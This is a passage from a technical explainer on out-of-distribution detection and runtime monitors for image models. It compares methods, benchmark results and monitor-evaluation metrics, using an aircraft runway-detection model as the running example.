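Some methods change the model itself. Outlier Exposure shows the classifier a second collection of images during training and teaches it to give every class the same share for them. For K classes, it adds this term to the training loss for each outlier:

−(1/K) × Σ_i log p_i

The term is lowest when every p_i equals 1/K. Liu and colleagues train on the energy instead:

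max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first part of the loss penalises normal images with energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energy below m_out. If m_in is −20 and m_out is −5, a normal image at −17 adds 3² = 9 to the loss and an outlier at −9 adds 4² = 16. Training therefore separates the two groups by energy. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced the average FPR95 from 33% to 3%.

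Their outliers came from a huge collection of small images from the web, excluding any that also appeared in CIFAR-10. A team working with runway images would have to decide which outliers to collect. Breitenstein and colleagues warn that a detector trained on particular corner cases may recognise only similar ones. For example, a model trained to reject images of fog and of cows on the runway might reject both reliably and still accept an image of a hot-air balloon.

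Developers can also synthesise outliers. One approach trains a generator to produce images just outside the normal range. VOS, an early detector for models that locate objects, instead generates outlier features by sampling from the low-density regions of Gaussians fitted to each class. Synthesising outliers avoids the need to collect them, but the detector's performance depends on whether real unusual inputs resemble the artificial ones. Both approaches require the team to retrain the model and repeat its accuracy tests.

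### Comparing several predictions

An ensemble consists of several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single model by running it several times on each image and switching off a different random part of the network each time.

One way to measure disagreement is

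S(x) = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

where p_m is the set of shares from model m, p̄ is their average and H is entropy. If every model gives "runway" and "road" 50% each, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the models agree that the image is ambiguous. If half of them are certain of "runway" and the other half of "road", the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Five models take about five times as much computation as one. At 30 images a second, each model has less than 7 milliseconds per image if they run in turn. Because all five were trained on the same images, they can make the same mistake. If none of those images showed a taxiway, all five might classify a taxiway as a runway with high confidence.

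### Using foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model, on captioned images. CLIP converts each image or piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors of matching images and text point in similar directions.

Maximum Concept Matching turns CLIP into a detector. Developers write a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a runway", and measure the similarity s_i between the image and each caption. The score is then

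S(x) = 1 − max_i (e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j))

Developers don't have to train anything on their own images. However, a single caption would always get a share of 100%, so a team working on runway images would have to add captions for alternatives such as roads and rivers. The threshold also needs careful setting because the largest shares lie close together. For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12 give a largest share of 37%, while 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 give 34%.

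Like a list of parameters, the captions cover only the cases that someone thought of. A closed runway still matches "a photo of a runway" better than "a photo of a river", and the team could add "a closed runway marked with a cross" only if they had anticipated that case.

A foundation model can also supply the features for Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. Its features may represent crosses, vehicles and snow even if the runway model's features do not. The detector compares each input with the team's stored runway images, so an input can count as unusual even if the foundation model was trained on similar images.

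More capable models don't always make better detectors. Müller and Hein compared 44 ImageNet classifiers, many of them first trained on larger collections. In one difficult test, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58% with a classifier that was 87.1% accurate, but only 31% with one that was 84.5% accurate. Dividing the features by their length consistently improved results across the models. Limited computing power is another obstacle on an aircraft. Dario and colleagues (2026) used a very small version of the YOLO object detector because the system has to run in real time. A large foundation model could need far more computation than the model it monitors.

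### When one input holds many objects

Most of these methods were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Other tasks need scores for individual objects, pixels or moments.

#### Object detection

When a model draws boxes around objects, a detector can score each box separately, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of objects. If each image contains 20 normal objects and the detector has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, it flags at least one object in 64% of images. To reduce this to 5% of images, the false-alarm rate per object would have to be about 0.26%.

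The model may not draw a box around an unknown object. Training teaches it to treat everything without a label as background, so it can treat a cow on the runway as background, just like grass. The runway itself can also end up without a box. Dario and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.695, and if this removes the only box, a method that scores boxes has nothing to score.

There are several ways to deal with missing boxes:

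- Score the whole image, for instance with the four measured properties, in addition to the boxes.
- Score the low-confidence boxes before discarding them.
- Compare the output with other information. If satellite navigation puts the aircraft 1 nautical mile from a runway, an empty result is itself a reason for an alarm.
- Train a separate model to find objects that the main one missed. Dario and colleagues mention such a detector for traffic signs.

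Simple checks on the bounding boxes can also help. For example, a box is suspicious if it is twice as tall as the runway could appear from that distance, regardless of its confidence score. But detecting unusual arrangements of familiar objects, such as an aircraft parked across the runway, requires a rule or model for where objects should be.

#### Pixel-wise segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, even when the pixel belongs to an unknown object. Detectors can compute softmax, energy or ensemble scores for each pixel to produce a map of unusual areas.

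*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does the same with nearest neighbours. It divides the image into a grid and takes the segmentation model's features at each location. A location's score is the average distance from its features to the k closest reference features from the training images. Comparing every location with every reference feature takes a lot of computation. A 64 by 64 grid and 100,000 reference features require about 410 million distances per image.

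Another method generates a new image from the model's predicted classes and compares it with the original. If the model labelled a cow as tarmac, the generated image shows tarmac where the original shows a cow, and the method detects the cow from this difference.

The threshold is harder to choose for individual pixels than for whole images. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has over a million pixels, so a false alarm rate of 5% per pixel would flag about 52,000 of them in an ordinary image. Developers therefore have to combine neighbouring pixels into regions and ignore the small ones, but this can also remove a distant obstacle.

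#### Lidar

Each point in a lidar scan comes from a laser pulse that bounced off a surface. A team can measure the number of points, the strength of the reflections and the share of pulses that never return, instead of brightness and saturation. Fog and heavy rain can change all three. Feature-based methods work much as they do for images, because the model converts lidar points into features too.

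Distance complicates the comparison. A lidar that sends a pulse every 0.2° horizontally and vertically places about 200 points on a one-metre-square surface 20 metres away, but only about 8 at 100 metres. A normal object far away may therefore look as unusual as a strange one nearby. Developers can limit the comparison to objects at a similar distance, but eight points may not be enough to tell a box from an animal.

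Lidar measures shape directly, so if a group of points rises above the ground and the model has given it no label, the system can still treat it as an obstacle.

#### Video

A network trained on video of normal driving predicts the next image, and the score is the difference between the prediction and the actual image. Breitenstein and colleagues recommend this approach for unusual events because it needs only normal video for training. A truck that suddenly drives onto the runway would produce a large error, but the painted cross would not, because it stays in the same place on the ground and the network can predict it from earlier images.

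Developers can also check the model's outputs over time for objects that vanish or change class. This check would flag the repeated label changes in the Tempe crash.

Another option is to require several alarms in a short period. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, three or more alarms in five images would occur only 0.12% of the time. In real video the errors persist, because the pale fields that cause a false alarm in one image are still there in the next. Waiting for five images also takes a sixth of a second at 30 images a second.

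### The methods compared

The entries below are tendencies that follow from how each method works. Results for a particular model can differ.

| Method | Covariate shift | Semantic shift | Computing cost in use | Outlier examples needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured image properties | Yes, if a measured property changes | Rarely | Very low | No |
| Autoencoder | Often, but plain images can pass | Sometimes; small objects barely affect the average | One extra network | No |
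| Softmax and energy | Only if the logits change | Only if the logits change | Almost none | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Often; can miss plain images without normalisation | Often, but weak for slight differences | Low | No |
| Nearest neighbours | If the features change | If the features represent the new content | Memory and search time | No |
| ViM | If the features or logits change | If the features or logits change | Low | No |
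| ReAct | If it causes very large features | If it causes very large features | Almost none | Only to tune the cap |
| Box abstraction | If features leave their usual ranges | If features leave their usual ranges | Very low | No |
| Training with outliers | If it resembles the examples | If it resembles the examples | None extra, but requires retraining | Yes, real or synthetic |
| Ensembles and dropout | If the predictions disagree | If the predictions disagree | Several runs per image | No |
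| Vision-language models | Weak, because captions mostly describe content | If the captions separate the cases | High | No, but requires captions |

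## How well do detectors perform in tests?

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test images with agreed rules. Each benchmark treats one set of images as normal and another as unusual. A classifier trains on normal images, and the detector then scores a mixture of new normal images and unusual ones. The test measures how well the scores separate the two sets, regardless of whether the classifier labels each image correctly.

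The difficulty of the test depends largely on which unusual images it uses. "Far" OOD images are obviously different from the normal ones, such as house numbers when the normal images show animals. "Near" OOD images resemble the normal ones, such as a fur seal when the classifier was trained on sea lions but not fur seals. For the runway model, a photograph of a kitchen would be far, and one of a closed runway marked with a painted cross would be near. The near cases matter more because a camera in an aircraft's nose is more likely to encounter them.

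### The OpenOOD benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under the same rules. It used four image collections as normal data: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, ImageNet-1K with 1,000 classes, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Developers may tune a detector on a separate set of unusual images whose classes don't appear in the test.

For ImageNet-1K, the test has 45,000 normal images and five collections of unusual images. The near group contains SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet classes) and NINCO (5,879 hand-checked images). The far group contains plants from the iNaturalist website, a collection of textures, and OpenImage-O (a varied set of photographs).

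These are some AUROC scores, in percent, for methods that developers can add to a finished classifier. ASH, like ReAct, alters the classifier's internal values before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
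| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, the best of these methods beat the 2016 softmax baseline by more than 10 points on far images but by only about 2 points on near ones. Changing the training helped more, with ASH reaching 82.2% on near images when the classifier had also trained on deliberately distorted images.

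Near images are harder partly because of how the images were grouped. Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by content for CIFAR, but by how well existing detectors did on them for ImageNet-1K. The gap between near and far on ImageNet-1K is therefore not independent evidence that similar-looking images are harder.

On CIFAR-100, training with unusual examples gave the highest score on the near group, 88.3%, but only 81.4% on the far group, where several other methods did better. Zhang and colleagues explain that the unusual examples used in training resembled one of the near test collections.

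A further "full-spectrum" test counted blurred, noisy or restyled images of familiar classes as normal. The near AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points, because detectors tended to flag the altered images too. This is a mistake in some applications but not in others. A photo-sorting program should still label a blurred dog, but the runway model should flag a foggy runway because its ODD excludes fog. A team that picks the detector with the best full-spectrum score could end up with one that fails to flag fog.

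### Rankings that change with the test

ASH came first in the table on ImageNet-1K and last on CIFAR-10. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues had already found such reversals in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), which compared softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. None of the three beat another on every pair, so testing only a few pairs could have made any of them look best.

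In two small artificial examples, the better detector depends on where the unusual points lie. In the first, they lie far from all the normal points and also far from the boundary between the two classes. A classifier is most confident far from that boundary, so a detector based on softmax confidence rates every unusual point as more normal than every normal point, and its AUROC is 0%. A detector based on distance to the training examples gets 100%. In the second example, the unusual points lie close to the boundary and next to a few stray normal points. The softmax detector gets 100% and the distance detector 32.5%.

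Results also depend on the amount of training data. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets, but on only 3 when Tajwar and colleagues used a tenth of the images. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats the ImageNet-1K test with Swin-T, a transformer, instead of ResNet-50, the older network used for the figures in the table. With Swin-T, ASH had an AUROC of 42% to 47% on each of the three far collections, which is worse than guessing. The paper's own method, VNS, had the lowest average false positive rate of the twelve detectors compared, at 39% against 58% for softmax, but a version of Mahalanobis distance did better on iNaturalist and nearest neighbours did better on textures.

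The detector that ranks highest in a published table therefore may not be the best one for a team's own model. The team has to repeat the comparison with that model and with images from the kind of camera the model uses.

### Normal objects in the unusual collections

A benchmark can also mislabel normal images as unusual. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*) checked 400 random images from each of twelve collections that researchers were using as unusual images for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as normal if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background.

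| Supposedly unusual collection | Images that contained a normal object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the category names. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other errors are accidental, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped".

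These errors penalise good detectors. A detector that passed 95% of images with normal objects and flagged every image without one would still appear to miss 0.95 × 57% ≈ 54% of the unusual images in Species. *In or Out?* gives an example in which a strong classifier recognised oranges behind a flying fox and was scored as a miss, while a weaker one was scored as a success after mistaking the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence.

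The errors can also raise a detector's score. In a 2026 test described below, the best detector on Places accepted only 25% of the images as normal. If more than half of the images contain a normal object, the detector must have flagged roughly 30% of the collection even though those images contained one, and the benchmark counted all of those flags as correct.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO by inspecting every image themselves and sorting the images into 64 classes. Per-class scores show failures that are not visible in an average. At a 5% false alarm rate, their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 84% of doughnuts (which the classifier often took for bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas.

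They also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, called unit tests, and suggest that a detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images. ViM and two versions of Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With one common classifier, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image as normal, while softmax flagged them all. This is a serious weakness for a landing camera, which may fly into cloud or have its lens covered. The tests take little effort to run, and they are still needed when a detector has a good average score on photographs.

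### The newest results

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. Another group had rechecked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. In 358 of the 655, the object is closely related to the class on the original label.

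The study combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors. The following figures are for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight. The study's FPR95 is the percentage of unusual images that a detector misses when its false alarm rate is 5%.

| Unusual images | Misses per 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1 | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 6 | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 17 | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | 33 | 92.7% |
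| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65 | 84.2% |

With the same classifier and false alarm rate, misses rise from 1 to 65 per hundred unusual images. The difference looks much smaller in AUROC. At this threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 96.7% still misses one unusual image in six.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Each comes from the detector that did best out of 21 on that collection (ViM on the plants, Mahalanobis++ on NINCO), but a team has to choose its detector before it knows what unusual images will arrive.

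Fi-ImageNet-1k, however, is hard by design. Every image in it passed a human check when ImageNet was made, so 65 misses per hundred is not an estimate for unusual images in general. The images also come from the same source as the normal ones, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising a different camera or style. But this means that they are not strictly OOD, and the ImageNet training set may contain similar fish with the same wrong label. The test images are unusual only because no class in the list is correct for them.

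Larger models have not solved the problem. DINOv3-7B, a foundation model with 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L, had the best result of the eight classifiers, at 64 misses per hundred, compared with 65 for EVA02-L. That difference is well within the sampling error of about two points for 655 images.

Vision-language models, which compare an image with captions, did worse at first, missing 72 to 87 per hundred. They improved when Rozumnyi and colleagues added captions for things outside the 1,000 classes and flagged images that matched those captions better. Captions from a general dictionary helped only a little, while asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each class helped much more. The best model, SigLIP2, then missed 51 per hundred, the lowest rate of any usable detector in the study.

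### Had the models already seen the unusual classes?

Modern classifiers often start from a model trained on a much larger dataset, which may include the classes that a benchmark treats as out-of-distribution. This overlap certainly exists when EVA02-L is tested on SSB-hard, because the model trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K and the benchmark takes its classes from ImageNet-21K. Overlap is hard to rule out for models trained on huge numbers of web images.

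Earlier training of this kind does not guarantee detection, however. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K improved most detectors that use internal features, but the improvement was not substantially different for unusual classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than for those that don't. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K recognized 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, yet the best detector in *In or Out?*, which used a model also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, missed nearly all of them.

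A further experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues helps to explain this. They gave the vision-language models captions with the correct names of all 522 kinds of object in Fi-ImageNet-1k. SigLIP2 then missed 6% of the images instead of 51%. Its features could already distinguish the objects, but the detector needed the correct names to compare them with, and no team would have those names in advance.

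These scores are therefore still informative despite pre-training. A foundation model trained on thousands of online images of closed runways could help protect a runway model trained on none. But a good score may partly reflect that training, and it would then be a poor guide to how well the detector handles things that are new to both models, such as a type of runway lighting introduced after they were trained.

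### Street scenes

Most benchmark images show one main object, whereas a driving or landing camera captures a whole scene. Schmidt and colleagues tested their distinction between covariate and semantic corner cases on street scenes. They used Cityscapes, a collection without bad weather, as the normal data.

For covariate shifts, one study averaged a segmentation model's features over the whole image and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the results. Images with a low density under this mixture counted as unusual. The study doesn't specify which class its FPR95 treats as positive, so the figure could be either a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

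| Unusual images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| A2D2 (a smaller change of surroundings) | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Indian Driving Dataset (a larger change of surroundings) | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.1% | 4.5% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.5% | 64.1% |

The best scores need some caution because ACDC, A2D2 and the Indian data come from separate recording projects, so the detector may have responded to a different camera as much as to snow or unfamiliar streets. Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem because it adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images, and the detector scored much lower on it.

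Fog density explains part of that result. The AUROC was 67.8% for light fog, 87.2% for medium fog and 98.5% for dense fog. Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog barely affected the segmentation. One model's overlap with the correct labels was 75.8% in light fog and 68.5% in dense fog. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on three densities of one kind of fog.

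A simpler detector, which averaged the segmentation model's uncertainty over all the pixels, had an AUROC of only 9.5% on the Indian images. The model's uncertainty was usually lower on the unfamiliar streets than on the familiar ones.

The researchers pasted white boxes onto the images to imitate a sensor fault. The mixture detector improved steadily as the boxes grew from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image and was perfect for larger ones. It was unreliable for boxes smaller than 0.7%, so the researchers left those out of the analysis. The painted cross in the runway example covers 0.5% of the image, which suggests that a detector like this one would often miss it.

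Schmidt and colleagues tested how well two segmentation models, U3HS and Prior2Former, detect small objects pixel by pixel. They used Lost and Found, a collection of road scenes with unexpected obstacles, and made a second version with artificial fog. They reported average precision instead of AUROC. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged over many thresholds.

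| Fog | U3HS: average precision | U3HS: FPR95 | Prior2Former: average precision | Prior2Former: FPR95 | Whole-image fog detection: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 26.1% | 66.6% | 16.8% | – |
| Light | 51.7% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| Medium | 49.6% | 43.8% | 68.2% | 15.3% | 70.3% |
| Dense | 50.1% | 40.8% | 69.6% | 17.6% | 88.2% |

Fog made U3HS clearly worse at finding obstacles but hardly affected Prior2Former. Some models therefore find unknown objects in bad weather better than others, and a test in clear weather would not have shown how large the difference is.

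Even the better model's figures are high if FPR95 here means the false alarm rate, as is common in obstacle detection. To catch 95% of obstacle pixels in clear weather, Prior2Former would wrongly flag 16.8% of ordinary pixels, or about 176,000 in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. If FPR95 instead means the miss rate, the model misses about 17% of obstacle pixels while raising false alarms on 5% of ordinary pixels.

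A detector's score on one dataset may also carry over poorly to another. In the last column, the AUROC for dense fog was 98.5% on Cityscapes but 88.2% on Lost and Found, with the same kind of detector and the same simulated fog density.

### Unusual images from a new source

Some developers fit a detector to examples of unusual images and usually test it on images held back from the same collection. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise features specific to that collection. For example, a detector fitted to 500 images of fog from one simulator could pass a test on 500 more from the same simulator and fail in real fog.

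Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the size of this effect on 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 types of CIFAR-100 classifier. They fitted each detector in two ways. In one, it saw half of an unusual collection and they tested it on the other half. In the other, it saw only different unusual collections, and the test images came from a source that was entirely new to it. The figures are average AUROC scores:

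| Detector | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, no unusual images used | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum of 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weighted sum of all the classifier's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, the detector that used all the features scored almost 10 points higher than the fixed formula in the usual test, but only 2.5 points higher on a new source. On CIFAR-100, it scored nearly 14 points higher in the usual test but 6 points lower on a new source, so a team that relied on the usual test would have switched to the worse detector.

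Lee and Kang found that using unusual images to choose a single setting was harmless, as long as the images came from a separate collection. Researchers are supposed to tune their methods this way for OpenOOD, so this work does not undermine OpenOOD's scores for simple detectors. Lee and Kang also found that the gap between the two kinds of test shrank as they fitted the detector to more collections of unusual images, but some of the gap remained after they had used every collection they had.

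A runway team could copy this approach by leaving out one condition at a time, for example by fitting its detector to images of night, snow and vehicles on the runway and then testing it on fog. The results would help the team choose between detectors and give a more realistic miss rate for conditions the detector has not seen. But a detector that missed 10% of the fog, snow and vehicle images could still miss every image of a kind that nobody had collected.

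## Does finding unusual inputs find the model's mistakes?

The benchmarks above measure how well a detector separates unusual images from normal ones, but a landing depends on whether the model has drawn its box around the runway. A detector that flags every foggy image and passes every clear one could still pass a clear image in which the model has boxed a taxiway.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge runtime monitors by the model errors they catch. A runtime monitor checks a model in operation and can reject its answers. A perfect monitor would accept every input on which the model is correct, known as the model scope, and reject all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

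### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Unlike a perfect monitor, a perfect OOD detector would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

Guérin and colleagues also object that OOD has no exact boundary. When they moderately brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a classifier's accuracy dropped by about 13% but stayed above 80%. People can disagree about whether those images are OOD, but anyone with the labels can check whether the classifier was right.

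To measure the mismatch, the researchers paired each of three normal image collections with nine unusual ones. Three contained new classes, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. They tested each pair on two classifiers, for 54 tests in total. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

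In at least half of the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, and it rejected many images the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 7% depends heavily on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of normal images wrong. In a test with 10,000 normal images and 10,000 images of new classes, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. With only 100 images of new classes, the classifier makes 600 errors and the same detector catches 17%. Unusual inputs are usually rare in operation, so the mismatch could be much larger there than in these tests.

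The researchers then compared six real monitors. The box-abstraction monitor, which records the range of each internal feature on normal inputs, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. A team that chose its monitor by OOD scores could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. The box monitor improved slightly when the researchers built its boxes only from training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

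### What the detectors respond to

Guérin and colleagues question whether OOD detection is the right goal. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual methods can achieve it. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based methods measure whether the model's choice of label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

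In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Because it had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Even when the features do contain the difference, a detector may not pick out the parts that show it. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed the unusual images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

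Logit-based methods fail in a different way. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so it is reasonable for a classifier to have low confidence in any single label. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of new classes was only about 60%. Across 14 classifiers, logit-based methods missed over 60% of unusual images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

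The usual remedies have limits of their own:

- Training with unusual examples reduced one classifier's accuracy on altered images by over 10%, so the detector improved at the expense of the model it was meant to protect.
- An extra "other" class worked only for things similar to its examples. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
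- Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty that shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited normal data it would vanish, although unusual inputs would still exist.
- Larger models helped slowly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and unusual images, to estimate the best result that any detector could get from those features. With the largest model they tested, it still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult collection.

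That last test used a linear classifier, so a more flexible detector might do better with the same features. The argument is also weaker against detectors that use features from a separate foundation model.

A monitor can fail by Li and colleagues' standard and still be useful by Guérin and colleagues'. For example, an alarm on a photograph with several objects is a false alarm if the aim is to find unusual inputs, but it may be justified if the aim is to find errors, because the classifier could easily name the wrong object.

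*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a related problem in which some apparent detection failures are errors in the test. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, which is worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unusual, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After the classifier was retrained without memos, the detector's AUROC was 91.1%.

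However, a gap remained in 19 tests without this error. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. This result supports Li and colleagues' view, though it comes from a single independent researcher.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

If errors are what matter, a monitor needs a different kind of score. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. S is a score for how safe the events that follow a prediction are, and M is a score for how well the system carries out its task. Each measure is an average over the inputs:

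Safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)

Availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every unnecessary rejection is equally disruptive. Safety gain is then the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

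Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 25, including 8 of the misread ones. The safety gain is 8%, the residual hazard 12% and the availability cost 17%. A monitor that rejected 25 images at random would catch 5 errors on average, so this one is better than chance. Safety gain alone doesn't show this, because a monitor can raise it by rejecting more images.

Scoring a monitor image by image can also give a misleading picture of the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that stopped the car when image contrast was too low or a box appeared suddenly. They ran the same scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Scored image by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But without the monitor, 15% of the runs would have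 ended in a collision, and it prevented only half of those collisions while the car lost 80% of its driving time. Each alarm ended the run, so one false alarm could take away many seconds of driving, and a less drastic response would have reduced that loss.

In another of their examples, a monitor checks possible landing zones for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by zone, but only about a third when measured by where the drone actually landed, because a false alarm about a good zone could leave the drone with nowhere safe to go.

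*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to evaluate a monitor for an automated car.

### Three monitors for the runway model

Dario and colleagues used the simple version to test three monitors in series on the runway model:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges of the landing cone. The real system would take these values from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
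2. The OOD monitor checks the four measured image properties, such as brightness.
3. The out-of-model-scope monitor is a box-abstraction monitor that checks the logits behind each rectangle the model draws.

The first two run before the model and the third runs after it. The image collection has no weather records, so the ODD monitor checked only the cone, not the requirement for clear daylight. The researchers developed the model on the 7,868 training images inside the cone.

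They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The model was counted as wrong if it missed the runway, drew an extra box or drew a box that didn't match the correct one closely enough. Two boxes matched if the area they shared was at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

The last column below follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
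|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Without monitors, the model's output was wrong for 20.2% of the images. All three monitors together caught nearly half of these errors, leaving undetected errors in 10.5% of the images. But they also rejected correct outputs for 31.1% of the images.

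Most of the improvement came simply from rejecting many images. Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and left undetected errors on 10.5%. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors on about 12.0%. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two didn't lower that rate.

The model had misread 38% of the images rejected by the out-of-model-scope monitor, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. The last two figures are barely above the model's overall error rate, so on ordinary synthetic images, being unusual by the ODD or OOD monitor's measure was almost unrelated to being misread.

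Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. They would have caught about 51% if each had caught errors independently of the others. The monitors caught largely different errors, but no more so than expected by chance.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which exists to keep the aircraft within the conditions its designers planned for. It counts a correct answer outside the landing cone as lost availability, although the developers never claimed that the model would work there. About a fifth of the test images were outside the cone. On real approaches the share would probably be much smaller, and so would the loss of availability.

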